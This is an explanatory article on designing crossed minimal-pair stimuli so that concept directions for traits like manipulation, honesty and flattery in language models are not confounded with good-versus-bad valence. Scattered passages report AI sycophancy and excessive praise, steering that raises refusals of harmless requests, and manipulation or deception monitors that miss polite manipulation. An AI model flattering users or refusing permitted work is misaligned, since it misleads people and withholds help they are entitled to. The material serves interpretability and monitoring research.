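# Two-by-two minimal pairs for separating a behavioral trait from its evaluative valence

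## Why a direction meant for one trait can measure good versus bad

A two-by-two set of minimal pairs is a collection of short texts for studying how a language model represents a behavioral trait such as manipulation, honesty or flattery. The two texts in a minimal pair differ in one intended respect and as little as possible in any other. The two-by-two set independently varies the trait and evaluative valence, which is how good or bad a reader takes something to be.

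Researchers usually look for a trait inside a model by comparing texts that show the trait with texts that lack it. But manipulative texts also tend to be nastier than honest ones, so comparing them can end up measuring nastiness instead. If it does, a chatbot monitor meant to detect manipulation would detect unpleasantness and miss polite manipulation.

### Activations, directions and cosines

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called an activation for each token. Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat, which many studies in this field have used, has 32 layers. Each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

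Much of the research relies on the hypothesis that models encode concepts as directions in activation space, so that an activation further along the direction for "cheerful" belongs to a more cheerful text. A concept direction is a vector that researchers hope will track one concept in this way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, which covers some concepts, from a strong form, which covers nearly all. Braun finds good evidence for the weak form and judges the strong form almost certainly false.

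The most common way to compute a concept direction is to take a difference in means. The researcher runs two groups of texts through the model, averages the activations of each group at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. Braun, for example, takes a question that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and completes it once with the impatient answer and once with the patient one. The average difference between the activations at the two answer letters, taken over 250 questions, is the direction for short-sightedness. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model generates text, which researchers call steering, should make its answers more short-sighted.

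To measure a concept in a new text, researchers project the text's activation onto the direction: they multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the length of the direction. A high projection suggests that the concept is present. To compare two directions, they use the cosine, which is the same sum of products divided by both lengths. It runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal), to -1 for opposites. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to orthogonal. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine between them is about 1/64, or 0.016, in size. A cosine of several tenths between two trait directions therefore seems to show something about how the model relates the traits, but it can also result from the texts used to find the directions.

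### A contrast that changes two things at once

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for manipulation and collects lines like "After all I've done for you, only a heartless person would refuse to take my Saturday shift." The comparison group has lines like "I'd be so grateful if you took my Saturday shift. I want to go to a concert, and no is a perfectly good answer." The first speaker tries to make the listener feel guilty, while the second states the real reason for asking. But the first line is also hostile and the second is warm.

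A little algebra shows what the difference in means contains. Let t be +1 for texts with manipulation and -1 for texts without it, and let v be +1 for good valence and -1 for bad. The average activation for each combination is then

mean(t, v) = m + tA + vV + tvI

where m is the average over all four combinations, A is the effect of the trait, V is the effect of valence, and I is the interaction, the extent to which the effect of the trait depends on the valence. All four are vectors. The formula assumes nothing about the model, because four vectors are enough to fit any four averages exactly. Hostile manipulation has t = +1 and v = -1, and warm honesty has t = -1 and v = +1, so

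hostile manipulation = m + A - V - I

warm honesty = m - A + V - I

difference = 2A - 2V

The overall mean and the interaction cancel, leaving the researcher with 2A - 2V, a mixture of manipulation and badness, instead of the intended 2A. Collecting more texts of the same kind reduces the random error in the average but does not remove the valence difference, because it is in every pair. The valence difference may even improve the usual signs of quality. Braun found, over 36 datasets of model behavior, that steering works more reliably when the activation differences of individual pairs point in similar directions, and a shared valence difference is one thing that would align them.

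A three-dimensional example shows how far the mixture can mislead. Let two unrelated traits have the effects A1 = (1, 0, 0) and A2 = (0, 1, 0), and let valence have the effect V = (0, 0, 3). The traits are orthogonal, with a cosine of exactly 0. If the researcher contrasts hostile examples of each trait with warm examples of its absence, the two directions come out as

2A1 - 2V = (2, 0, -6)

2A2 - 2V = (0, 2, -6)

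The sum of products is 36 and each vector has length √40, so the cosine is 36/40 = 0.90. Two unrelated traits therefore appear almost identical. Unrelated traits can also appear to be opposites. Flattery usually sounds pleasant, so a contrast between warm flattery and hostile candor gives 2A2 + 2V = (0, 2, 6), whose cosine with the first direction is -0.90. The researcher might then report that the model represents flattery as the opposite of manipulation.

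The direction works no better as a detector. The table shows the projection of each combination onto the supposed manipulation direction, (2, 0, -6), with m and I set to zero.

| Combination | t | v | Average activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile manipulation | +1 | -1 | (1, 0, -3) | 3.16 |
| Hostile honesty | -1 | -1 | (-1, 0, -3) | 2.53 |
| Warm manipulation | +1 | +1 | (1, 0, 3) | -2.53 |
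| Warm honesty | -1 | +1 | (-1, 0, 3) | -3.16 |

The projection separates the researcher's two original groups and would appear to work very well if tested on more texts like them. But it also scores honest, hostile texts far above warm, manipulative ones. Real detectors make similar errors. For example, *Position* (2026) reports that deception probes raise false alarms on sarcastic or recited lines.

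A two-by-two set fixes this by adding the missing combinations, so that each scene has a warm and a hostile version of both manipulation and honesty. Averaging over valence at each level of the trait, then subtracting one average from the other, cancels V and leaves 2A. The same design works for other pairs of qualities. *Value Entanglement* (2026), for example, used sentences in which moral and grammatical value varied independently.

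The size of this problem depends on how strongly real models encode valence. When the traits and valence are mutually orthogonal and the two traits have equal length, the spurious cosine between the two directions is |V|² / (|A|² + |V|²). This is 0.90 when V is three times as long as A, 0.50 when they are equally long, and 0.10 when V is a third as long.

### How strongly models encode valence

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a single dimension shared by many kinds of judgment. Their main model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 48 layers. They gave it 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as the statement that abortion should be legal, and asked it either to choose support or opposition or to give a rating from 0 to 9. They applied principal component analysis to the activations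 at the last token of 134 statements, selected so that the model supported about as many as it opposed. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

At layer 28, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variance. Position along it correlated with the model's choice at r = 0.892, and no other component's correlation reached 0.3. Lu and colleagues then steered the model along this component in tasks they had not used to find it. Steering made the model judge news headlines as more positive or more negative, depending on the direction, with regression slopes of 0.734 for two-way choices and 0.839 for ratings. When the model had to pick one of two words, steering changed its choice between valenced words like "correct" and "incorrect" (slope 0.795) but had no detectable effect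 on neutral pairs like "apple" and "banana" (slope 0.03). The steering results for value statements and headlines held in all eight models the team tested, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

To interpret the component, the team derived two more axes in the same way. A word-valence axis came from activations recorded while the model classified single words as positive or negative. A truth axis came from 100 questions about alphabetical order, such as whether "a" comes before "b". Projections onto the original component correlated at 0.964 with those onto the word-valence axis and at 0.995 with those onto the truth axis. Lu and colleagues concluded that the model represents "good" and "true" on a shared dimension, which they named the Valence-Assent Axis. Steering along it against the correct answer also altered the model's reasoning. For example, the model wrote that i comes before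 h in support of the claim that "ice" precedes "house".

Those two correlations overstate how alike the axes are, because projections can agree much better than the directions behind them. If a set of words falls into a positive and a negative cluster, any two directions that separate the clusters will give similar projections, even if they differ greatly in dimensions along which the words hardly vary. Correlating the vectors themselves gives 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth, and the valence figure ranges from 0.327 to 0.684 across the eight models. A correlation near 0.5 is still very large for vectors with thousands of dimensions, but it fits two axes that share a substantial part better than it fits one identical axis.

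The stimuli may also contain a confound. Lu and colleagues balanced the numbers of supported and opposed statements and of true and false ones, but not the valence of the answer words. In the alphabet task the model had to reply "right" or "wrong", a good word and a bad word, so the truth axis could record the valence of the word the model is about to produce. A crossed version would make some true statements call for a negative reply. Every task also required a judgment, and the analysis used activations from the last token before the answer. In the smallest model, position on the axis predicted the model's own answers to the alphabet questions almost perfectly (0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) but predicted the true answers much less well (0.719). The axis therefore seems to reflect readiness to agree more than truth. Lu and colleagues expect it to have little influence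 where nobody asks for a stance, so its strength when the model merely reads a passage remains uncertain.

In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and his colleagues had people rate words on dozens of scales, such as warm-cold, soft-hard and ugly-beautiful. They found that the ratings could be reduced with little loss to three factors, which they named evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same factors in the embedding matrix, the table that gives each token its vector before any layer processes it. They built 28 directions from antonyms, using ten pairs per direction, and projected 301 words onto each. Three components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variance, compared with about 11% for any three if the 28 directions had been unrelated. In all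 three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 that they examined, the bad-good direction loaded most heavily on the first component. The third component roughly matched activity. The second ran from plain and bland to spicy and colorful, so potency did not reappear.

This structure affects steering, so shifting the word "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind". Across all pairs of directions, these side effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the two directions, reaching about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

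The antonyms are unbalanced stimuli. Subtracting "cruel" from "kind" subtracts a bad word from a good one, so the resulting direction contains valence, and that alone gives a set of such directions a shared component. Kozlowski and colleagues regard the overlap as part of the meaning. When they applied whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between the dimensions of the space, the match between projections and human ratings fell by about 20%. They take this as a sign that forced separation distorts the concepts. Their objection is reasonable for a word like "kind", since being good is arguably part of being kind. It is weaker for a trait that the researcher defines by what a speaker does, such as hiding a relevant fact, because a person can do that in a pleasant voice and for a good purpose.

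*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 27 emotions from 211,225 labeled texts, subtracting the mean for neutral texts. In Llama 3.1-8B, the first principal component of these directions correlated at 0.89 with the model's own ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Combining several components gave a valence axis that correlated with the ratings at 0.97 and an arousal axis, from calm to activated, that correlated at 0.87.

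Steering along the valence and arousal axes changed behaviors that have no obvious tie to emotion. On XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, steering toward negative valence raised refusals from 8% to 55%, and steering equally far toward positive valence lowered them to 2%. On one set of political questions, steering toward negative valence cut sycophancy, measured as how often the model sided with the user's stated opinion, from 78% to 47%. But on another set of questions, steering in either direction along the valence axis reduced sycophancy. Arousal, which a study of good versus bad alone would have missed, was more effective and had much more consistent effects. Raising it reduced refusals and increased sycophancy on every benchmark, while steering along random directions did almost nothing.

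Sun and colleagues trace part of the effect to vocabulary. Refusals depend on tokens such as "can't" and "sorry", which lie toward the negative, low-arousal side of the space, while compliant replies begin with tokens such as "Here" and "Yes", which lie toward the positive side. Refusals and compliant answers therefore differ in valence from their first words. The axes also have a weakness, because they come from naturally occurring texts. Angry and grateful posts probably differ in subject and length as well as feeling, and a difference in means would include those differences too. The team also fitted the axes to human ratings of the emotions and obtained nearly the same valence axis, but both versions use the same texts.

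*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of character traits. It extracted 385 trait directions, such as cowardly-brave and cruel-kind, from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. For each pole, the model played fictional characters known for the trait and described what they would do in everyday scenarios. Each direction is the difference between the average activations for its two poles. Two components dominated the 385 directions. Intellectual competence explained 37% of the variance and separates knowledgeable, diligent and deep from ignorant, lazy and shallow. Interpersonal warmth explained 22%, with poles such as friendly-unfriendly and sunny-gloomy. Both components are evaluative, and Geng and colleagues match them to two axes that psychologists found in human judgments of personality in 1968, one for social and one for intellectual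 good and bad.

The stimuli could have produced much of this. The team screened the scenarios so that neither response would be more ethical or easier, but it did not balance the valence of the responses, and many of the poles differ in valence by definition. During screening, the team had flagged an ethical drawback on one side of 54 scales. When the prompt gave only the trait word, the model did not produce enough strong examples of the harmful pole for 18 of those 54. Adding a character's name solved that problem, but the characters people rate as most cruel are likely to be villains, and text about a villain contains more than cruelty. The result also varies with method. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examined trait directions in a Gemma, a Qwen and a Llama model, and the leading component ran from conscientious and calm to impulsive and edgy. The impulsive end included "whimsical" and "goofy"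 along with "bitter" and "petty", so the component is not simply good versus bad.

Directions built from contrasts that carry little valence can be nearly independent of a valence direction. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) built a valence direction from short passages about states such as contentment and dread, and used the same general procedure to build directions for indoor-outdoor, large-small and fast-slow. None of these three had a cosine with valence above 0.07 in absolute value. Berg and Kaiser then steered models while they processed text about one of two meaningless "zones", switched the steering off, and asked which zone to continue in. In five of seven models, the valence direction shifted the choice even though the visible text was identical in every condition. The other three directions had smaller effects. Valence is thus a strong signal that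 models act on, but it is not mixed into every direction that a researcher extracts. However, indoor and outdoor scenes are easy to describe without praise or blame. Only crossed stimuli can show whether a direction for manipulation would be equally free of valence if it were built from texts of equal valence.

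## Defining the trait and the valence so that they can vary separately

To write a warm and a hostile version of manipulation, a researcher needs a definition of manipulation that does not already include hostility. Personality psychologists faced the same difficulty with trait words. "Thrifty" and "stingy" both describe someone who spends little, but one is a compliment and the other a criticism. In 1967 the psychologist Dean Peabody arranged such words in sets of four, so that description and evaluation varied independently. Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody (2001), in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives*, recount the method and give several examples, including this one:

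| | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|
| Spends little | thrifty | stingy |
| Spends freely | generous | extravagant |

Psychologists usually measure personality on scales that run between opposites, and ordinary opposites lie on the diagonals of this table. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, for example, used the scales thrifty-extravagant and generous-stingy. Each runs from a good word to a bad one. In the notation introduced above, with t = +1 for spending little and v = +1 for a favorable word, the two scales measure

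thrifty - extravagant = 2A + 2V

generous - stingy = -2A + 2V

Half the difference between these lines is 2A, the description alone, and half their sum is 2V. Separating the two requires both diagonals, and a researcher who contrasts hostile manipulation with warm honesty has only one.

### How far people separate description from praise

Peabody asked people to infer one trait from another, for example whether a firm person is more likely to be severe or lenient. "Severe" matches "firm" in description, while "lenient" matches it in valence. Borkenau and Ostendorf (1989), in *Descriptive consistency and social desirability in self- and peer reports*, note that the descriptive match was judged more likely in all 70 comparisons. This went against the prevailing view, supported by Osgood's factors, that people mainly perceive others as good or bad.

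Rosenberg and Olshan soon defended the role of evaluation, arguing that people strongly tend to infer traits that match in valence, and Felipe published further evidence. Peabody (1970), in *Evaluative and descriptive aspects in personality perception*, reexamined both papers and took a more moderate position. He concluded that evaluative and descriptive relations are about equally important over many traits. In single judgments, description matters more when the words are closely related in description. The descriptive effects grow when people combine several traits. Since Peabody had chosen words with close descriptive relations, his 70 comparisons show that people can follow description against valence, but not that they usually do. Peabody (1978), in *In Search Of An Evaluative Factor*, was still disputing the importance of evaluation with another critic, de Boeck.

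Other evidence suggests that the descriptive part is real. In Peabody's *Group Judgments In The Philippines* (1968), Filipinos and Chinese residents of the Philippines rated their own group, each other's group, Americans and Japanese. The raters tended to disagree in evaluating each other's group but to agree on each group's descriptive traits. They may only have shared stereotypes, but if so, the stereotypes had a descriptive part that did not depend on liking. Saucier and colleagues found two similar descriptive dimensions in 435 English and 430 German adjectives after statistically removing each word's rated desirability. These dimensions were closely related to Peabody's, which ran from tight to loose and from assertive to unassertive.

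Instead of crossing trait and valence, a researcher could remove rated desirability or keep only neutral words. With texts, this would mean subtracting the part of each activation that valence ratings predict, or using only texts that readers find neither good nor bad. A crossed set keeps strongly valenced texts and balances them, which also lets a researcher measure the effect of valence and its interaction with the trait. A neutral set does not allow this.

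When people describe someone they know, valence has more influence. Borkenau and Ostendorf had 300 German adults rate themselves on 20 foursomes, each divided into two scales, such as lax-firm and severe-lenient. Three acquaintances rated each of them on the same scales. Someone who goes by the descriptive meaning of the words should choose firm and severe, or lax and lenient. But 66% of the self-ratings and 61% of the acquaintances' ratings were on the favorable side of both scales, for example firm and lenient. Such an answer can be accurate, because unfavorable words tend to be more extreme. The four words run from severe through firm and lenient to lax, so a moderate person is both more firm than lax and more lenient than severe. However, among ratings at the favorable extreme of one scale, about 75% were also favorable on the other, which moderation cannot explain.

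Strong opinions have a similar effect. In *Trait Attribution* (1984), 157 British students chose adjectives relating to drug use from sets that separated description from evaluation. When the two conflicted, students with more extreme attitudes tended to ignore the description. Scenes about strangers and ordinary subjects are therefore safer for a crossed set than scenes about politicians or drugs.

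Unfavorable texts, like unfavorable words, can be more extreme on the trait. A hostile manipulator, for example, can easily come across as more manipulative than a polite one. Suppose severe, firm, lenient and lax have trait strengths of +2, +1, -1 and -2. The favorable and unfavorable words both average 0, so the main effect of valence is unaffected. But the gap between the two trait levels is 4 for the unfavorable words and only 2 for the favorable ones. This produces an interaction of -0.5 even if valence has no influence on how a model represents the trait. Researchers should therefore check whether the unfavorable versions express the trait more extremely before interpreting an interaction.

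### Traits that did not fit into foursomes

Peabody left words for achievement and affiliation out of his 1967 selection because he could not separate their description from their evaluation. He brought them back in *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984). Ten undergraduates judged what 120 traits (30 new) implied about a person's position on 55 scales (15 new). The scales produced factors that mixed description and evaluation. Peabody could rotate these factors (choose new axes for the same data) to get general evaluation and several descriptive dimensions. Rotation separates the two only mathematically, and it does not provide a common word for a bad way of being warm or a good way of being careless.

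The missing words follow a pattern. Peabody and Goldberg sorted 40 of their 57 scales into six groups. Assertiveness and impulsiveness each have an opposite with favorable words of its own, such as "modest" and "peaceful" for the opposite of assertiveness. Affiliation and conscientiousness have no such opposite, so the other end is a lack of friendliness or care.

"Honest" is also a difficult word because it clearly goes with approval in a way that "bold" does not. When judges compared the meanings of words, honest, moral and fair formed a small factor that Peabody and Goldberg called "values". In ratings of real people, this factor merged with agreeableness and conscientiousness. Peabody and Goldberg also had 126 students rate one person they liked and one they did not, on scales where 9 was the desirable end. The liked person averaged 7.3 on the three values scales and the other person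 4.4, while on assertiveness the averages were 6.4 and 6.7. Part of the gap in values may reflect real differences between the two people, since people have reason to dislike liars.

Even so, one of Borkenau and Ostendorf's sets of four German words covers a trait close to honesty. In English, the words are roughly "frank" and "tactless" for one end of the trait, and "diplomatic" and "dishonest" for the other. The set works because its trait, how openly someone speaks, is narrower than honesty. Diplomatic people hold things back, but they need not lie. When an everyday trait is hard to cross with valence, researchers can often use a narrower one instead.

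### Tone, outcome and moral valence

Peabody's tables have a single column for "favorable", but there is more than one way to be good, as the split between social and intellectual evaluation has already shown. *The evaluative face of a descriptive model* (2008) reports that Peabody's descriptive dimensions are independent of two evaluative ones, communion (roughly, warmth toward others) and agency (roughly, competence). Those distinctions suit judgments of a whole person. For short texts about a single act, a different division is more useful:

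- Tone valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the wording is.
- Outcome valence is how good or bad the result is for the person affected.
- Moral valence is how right or wrong readers judge the act to be.

A courteous salesman who plays on a widow's fears to sell her a useless insurance policy has a pleasant tone, but the outcome is bad and most readers would call the act wrong. A doctor who snaps at a patient to stop mixing two dangerous drugs has an unpleasant tone, a good outcome and, to most readers, a defensible reason. Outcome and moral valence differ mainly because of luck. If the widow's house burns down and the policy turns out to cover it, the outcome is good, but the salesman's conduct is no better.

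A set that crosses manipulation only with tone leaves moral valence unbalanced, because readers usually consider even polite manipulation wrong. Let M be the effect of moral valence. If readers judge all the manipulative versions wrong and all the honest ones right, averaging over tone cancels the tone effect, but the difference between manipulative and honest texts is still 2A - 2M. When A and M are orthogonal and equally long, this direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the trait effect A. When M is twice as long as A, the cosine falls to 0.45, and the direction mostly measures wrongdoing. As before, adding more texts of the same kind would not fix this.

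Balancing moral valence requires scenes in which the usual judgment is reversed. A man with chest pains refuses to get into an ambulance, and his wife says that he would go if he loved her. Her plea is manipulative, but it may save his life, and many readers would approve. For honesty, the reverse case is a truthful disclosure that betrays someone. Suppose that a woman is hiding at her neighbor's house from a violent former husband, and a visitor asks the neighbor where she is. Changing the visitor gives all four cells:

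| | Readers judge it right | Readers judge it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | The neighbor tells the woman's sister, who has come to help, where she is. | The neighbor tells the former husband where she is. |
| Dishonest answer | The neighbor tells the former husband that she has left town. | The neighbor tells the sister that she has left town. |

In this table, the right acts also have the better outcomes, so the valence effect mixes moral and outcome valence. This overlap does not distort the honesty effect, because the honest and dishonest acts each have one good outcome and one bad one. A second kind of valence contaminates the trait effect only if its average differs between texts with the trait and texts without it.

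### When one two-by-two set is enough

One set is enough if the researcher crosses the trait with one kind of valence and the other kinds are equal, on average, at both levels of the trait. The hiding scene meets this condition if the neighbor uses the same calm tone in all four versions. One set is also enough for a narrow claim. For example, a company that only wants to know whether its manipulation monitor reacts to rudeness can cross manipulation with tone, as long as it does not also claim that the monitor ignores wrongdoing.

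A researcher needs a third factor when two kinds of valence vary with the trait and neither can be held constant. In customer service chats, for instance, manipulation may be both more polite and morally worse than honest sales talk, and a monitor has to work at every level of politeness. Crossing trait, tone and moral valence takes eight versions of each scene. The researcher also needs all eight to test whether tone changes the effect of moral valence.

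Adding outcome valence brings the number of combinations to 16, which a standard shortcut from experimental design cuts to eight. The researcher codes each of the four factors as +1 or -1 and keeps only the combinations whose codes multiply to +1. Every factor remains balanced against every other, but some interactions become indistinguishable. For example, the interaction of trait with tone has the same pattern of signs as the interaction of outcome with moral valence.

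An option that takes less work is to build two separate sets, one crossing the trait with tone and the other crossing it with moral valence in neutral wording. If the trait effect is the same in both kinds of scene, the first set gives the direction 2A - 2M and the second gives 2A. The difference between them then estimates how much moral valence remains in the first direction.

### Defining traits by acts

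Trait names influence how people see a scene. Higgins, Rholes and Jones, in *Category Accessibility and Impression Formation*, exposed people to trait words such as "reckless" or "persistent" before they read about a stranger. When the words could apply to the stranger, they affected both how people characterized him and how favorably they judged him. Writers told to "make this manipulative" may likewise produce something nasty, because the word is an accusation. An instruction that names an act makes this less likely.

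The act-frequency approach in psychology defines traits this way, assessing personality through what people do in everyday situations. Many of its studies relied on people's memories of their acts, but Gosling, John and colleagues (1998) had observers record acts as they occurred. The equivalent for a text is being able to point to the words that perform the act.

Motives are a poorer basis for defining a trait. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed Google's Gemma 2 to agree with users for one of three reasons: warmth, a wish for approval, or fear of conflict. Over 948 situations, a language model given only the replies identified the type 57.8% of the time, while simple classifiers using Gemma's activations separated the three types perfectly from layer 14 onward. If a crossed set defined flattery as praise motivated by a wish for approval, raters often could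 not tell whether a text qualified. The result also suggests that if only the trait-present texts come with an instruction about motive, the activations may reflect that instruction.

The following definitions are narrow enough to work with:

- *Manipulation:* while asking for something, the speaker presents refusal as a lack of love or loyalty. In the trait-absent version, the speaker asks without doing so.
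- *Honesty:* the speaker answers a question with what he or she believes. In the trait-absent version, the speaker gives an answer that he or she believes to be false.
- *Flattery:* the speaker rates the hearer or the hearer's work more highly than the facts of the scene support. In the trait-absent version, the rating fits the facts, or there is none.

The next table crosses each trait with tone. In the manipulation scene, the speaker wants to borrow a car. In the honesty scene, the speaker knows the last bus leaves at ten. In the flattery scene, the hearer has handed in a routine report with two errors.

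| Cell | Manipulation | Honesty | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, pleasant | "Friends never refuse each other, do they? I'd love to have the car on Sunday." | "Happy to help! The last bus leaves at ten." | "Thanks so much! This is the best report we've ever had." |
| Present, unpleasant | "Only a fake friend would refuse. Give me the car on Sunday." | "Can't you read? The last bus leaves at ten." | "Stop pestering me. This is the best report we've ever had." |
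| Absent, pleasant | "The lake is too far to cycle. I'd love to have the car on Sunday." | "Happy to help! The last bus leaves at eleven." | "Thanks so much! This report has two errors." |
| Absent, unpleasant | "I'm sick of that filthy bus. Give me the car on Sunday." | "Can't you read? The last bus leaves at eleven." | "Stop pestering me. This report has two errors." |

The honesty scene is the cleanest because a single word changes the trait and only the opening changes the tone. The true time should be eleven in half of the scenes, so that the number alone does not reveal the trait. The outcome can still carry valence, since a traveler given the wrong time may be stranded. The scene can avoid this by having her leave at nine.

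In the manipulation scene, the unpleasant trait-present version insults the hearer, while the unpleasant trait-absent version insults the bus. A direction computed from such pairs could reflect hostility toward the hearer. "I'm sick of asking you" would match better than the insult to the bus. The act should also stay the same throughout a scene. Fleeson, Zirkel and Smith investigated whether some acts are more typical of a trait than others. If appeals to loyalty are more typical of manipulation than false deadlines are, a set that used appeals to loyalty in its hostile versions and false deadlines in its polite ones would confound tone with how manipulative the speaker seems.

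### Flattery in a flat tone

The flattery cells have a deeper problem, because the trait-present versions contain a favorable judgment of the hearer's work and the trait-absent versions contain an unfavorable one. Flat wording does not remove this difference. "This report ranks first among those the office has received" has no warmth, but the judgment is still favorable. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise as a positive evaluative statement about a user's attributes, performances or products. On that definition a favorable judgment is part of the trait, so changing the tone cannot remove it.

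A researcher can put the same judgment in the comparison text. The trait-absent version can contain accurate praise, so that both speakers call the report the best ever but only one is right. Vennemeyer and colleagues measure excessive praise similarly, by scoring how much praise a reply contains and subtracting the amount warranted by the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability. In one of their examples, strong praise for a simple sum is appropriate for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer.

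Identical replies have the same tone, but the difference between conditions then lies in the context. If one context contains an excellent report and the other a faulty one, the contexts themselves differ in valence. Varying the person's expected ability instead of the quality of the work avoids this, because a child and an engineer can solve the same sum equally well. But children and engineers also carry other associations, so a set should use several pairs of this kind.

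Vennemeyer and colleagues also distinguish praise by its target:

- Person praise is about the hearer: "You are brilliant."
- Process praise is about what the hearer did: "You thought this through carefully."
- Outcome praise is about the product: "That is a strong argument."

Outcome praise is unrelated to outcome valence, despite its name. Person praise directly states a favorable judgment of the hearer, while outcome praise only implies one, so flat outcome praise is probably the mildest version a writer can produce. All four cells of a scene should use the same type of praise. If the warm versions said "you are brilliant" and the flat ones said "that is a strong argument", the tone factor would also change the target of the praise. Trait-absent versions need care because even "That's correct" counts as praise of the lowest intensity in this scheme. A speaker can agree without praising,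 or praise someone while disagreeing, and other work has found that agreement and praise are also distinct inside models.

Whether praise is excessive depends partly on the reader's standards. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured agreement on this judgment with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two of the researchers reached 0.742. Two experienced schoolteachers who had seen only the definition of praise reached 0.581 with each other and averaged 0.454 with the researchers. A crossed set should therefore use clear cases, such as calling a report flawless when it has two errors.

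Collecting flattery from ordinary chats would add another confound, because flattery varies with topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but in only 1.3% of replies to economics questions. A direction built from such replies could easily encode the topic of the conversation.

### Concepts that evaluate by meaning

Some philosophers would object that a definition without praise or blame no longer defines the same trait. They call concepts such as cruelty "thick" because these concepts both describe and evaluate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* also lists "courageous", "generous", "murder" and "betray", and contrasts them with thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate without describing much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, calling an act selfish evaluates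 it as bad in some way, but the act must also involve putting oneself before others to some degree.

If the evaluation is part of the meaning, then an act that nobody could fault is not cruel, and one cell of the moral set must stay empty. A stronger objection is that cruel acts may have nothing in common except being bad in a particular way. If so, someone who did not share the disapproval could never work out which new acts count as cruel, and every neutral definition would pick out the wrong ones. The same may be true of manipulation. Some readers will say that the wife at the ambulance was not manipulating her husband, because she was right to press him.

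One reply is that the evaluation might be only an implication of how people use the word. Linguists test for such an implication by trying to cancel it. "Some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed, but a speaker can add "in fact, all of them did" without contradiction. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, applied the test to thick terms. Their results mostly support the objection, because the evaluation was only slightly easier to cancel than content that a word strictly entails. How easily it could be canceled also depended on whether the term was positive or negative.

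Some words have pleasant or unpleasant associations without being thick. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023) distinguish evaluative adjectives like "courageous" from merely value-associated ones like "sunny". Their evidence comes from large text collections, where "truly" and "really" often highlight a word's evaluative side. A trait that is only associated with bad things can be paired with either valence without changing its meaning.

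Peabody's foursomes provide another reply, since "thrifty" and "stingy" seem to share a description but differ in evaluation. But a defender of thick concepts can answer that stingy people save when they ought to give, which thrifty people do not. Borkenau and Ostendorf's point about extremity supports this answer, so the foursomes alone cannot settle whether the description can be separated from the evaluation.

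A better reply is to study a narrower act instead of cruelty itself. Knowingly causing pain is not the definition of cruelty, but a researcher can vary it separately from moral valence. For example, a physiotherapist knowingly causes pain when bending a stiff knee after surgery, and so does a bully who twists someone's arm. The resulting direction would represent causing pain, and the researcher should name it that. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who claims to have isolated cruelty without its badness, but not against research on the narrower act. Similarly, a direction from the manipulation scenes above would represent appeals to loyalty.

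Thickness of this kind also prevents only moral valence from varying separately from the trait. Cruelty can be polite, and it can benefit the victim by luck, so tone and outcome can still be crossed with it. The meaning of a word also doesn't determine how a model computes it. A model could represent pain and disapproval as two separate vectors and add them whenever it processes "cruel".

### A test for traits that cannot be crossed

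Borkenau and Ostendorf's rules for selecting sets of four words can be adapted into a test. They kept a set only if all four words met three criteria. First, the desirable words had to average above +1 and the undesirable ones below -1 on a scale from -3 to +3. Second, judges had to find each word more similar to its descriptive partner than to the word that shared its valence, so "firm" had to be closer to "severe" than to "lenient". Third, when other judges were asked which of those two words was more likely to apply to a firm person, they had to choose "severe".

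For texts, four versions of a scene replace the four words. In the trait-present versions, the wife at the ambulance appeals to love, and a son tells his mother that she would sign over her house if she loved him. In the trait-absent versions, the wife lists her husband's symptoms, and the son says that he wants to sell the house to pay his debts. Raters should score the wife's plea above +1 for moral valence and the son's below -1. They should find her way of asking more like the son's plea than like listing the symptoms. When asked what she would do the next time she wanted something, they should predict another appeal to love. Texts, unlike single words, also need a check that raters given only the act definition find the act in both trait-present versions and in neither of the others.

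If a version fails on valence, the writer revises it but must keep the act. Suppose two writers work separately on 20 scenes each, and in nearly all of them every revision that passes on valence loses the act. The researcher can then conclude that the trait, as defined, cannot be crossed with that kind of valence. The number of scenes is a convention. Using two writers guards against mistaking one person's lack of ideas for a property of the trait.

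The definition "causes pain for the pleasure of it" would probably fail for moral valence. To make readers approve, the writer has to give the speaker a good reason for causing pain, and a speaker who acts for that reason is no longer doing it for pleasure. "Knowingly causes pain" would pass. If a definition fails, the researcher can narrow it, cross the trait with tone or outcome instead, or report that the direction mixes the trait with moral valence.

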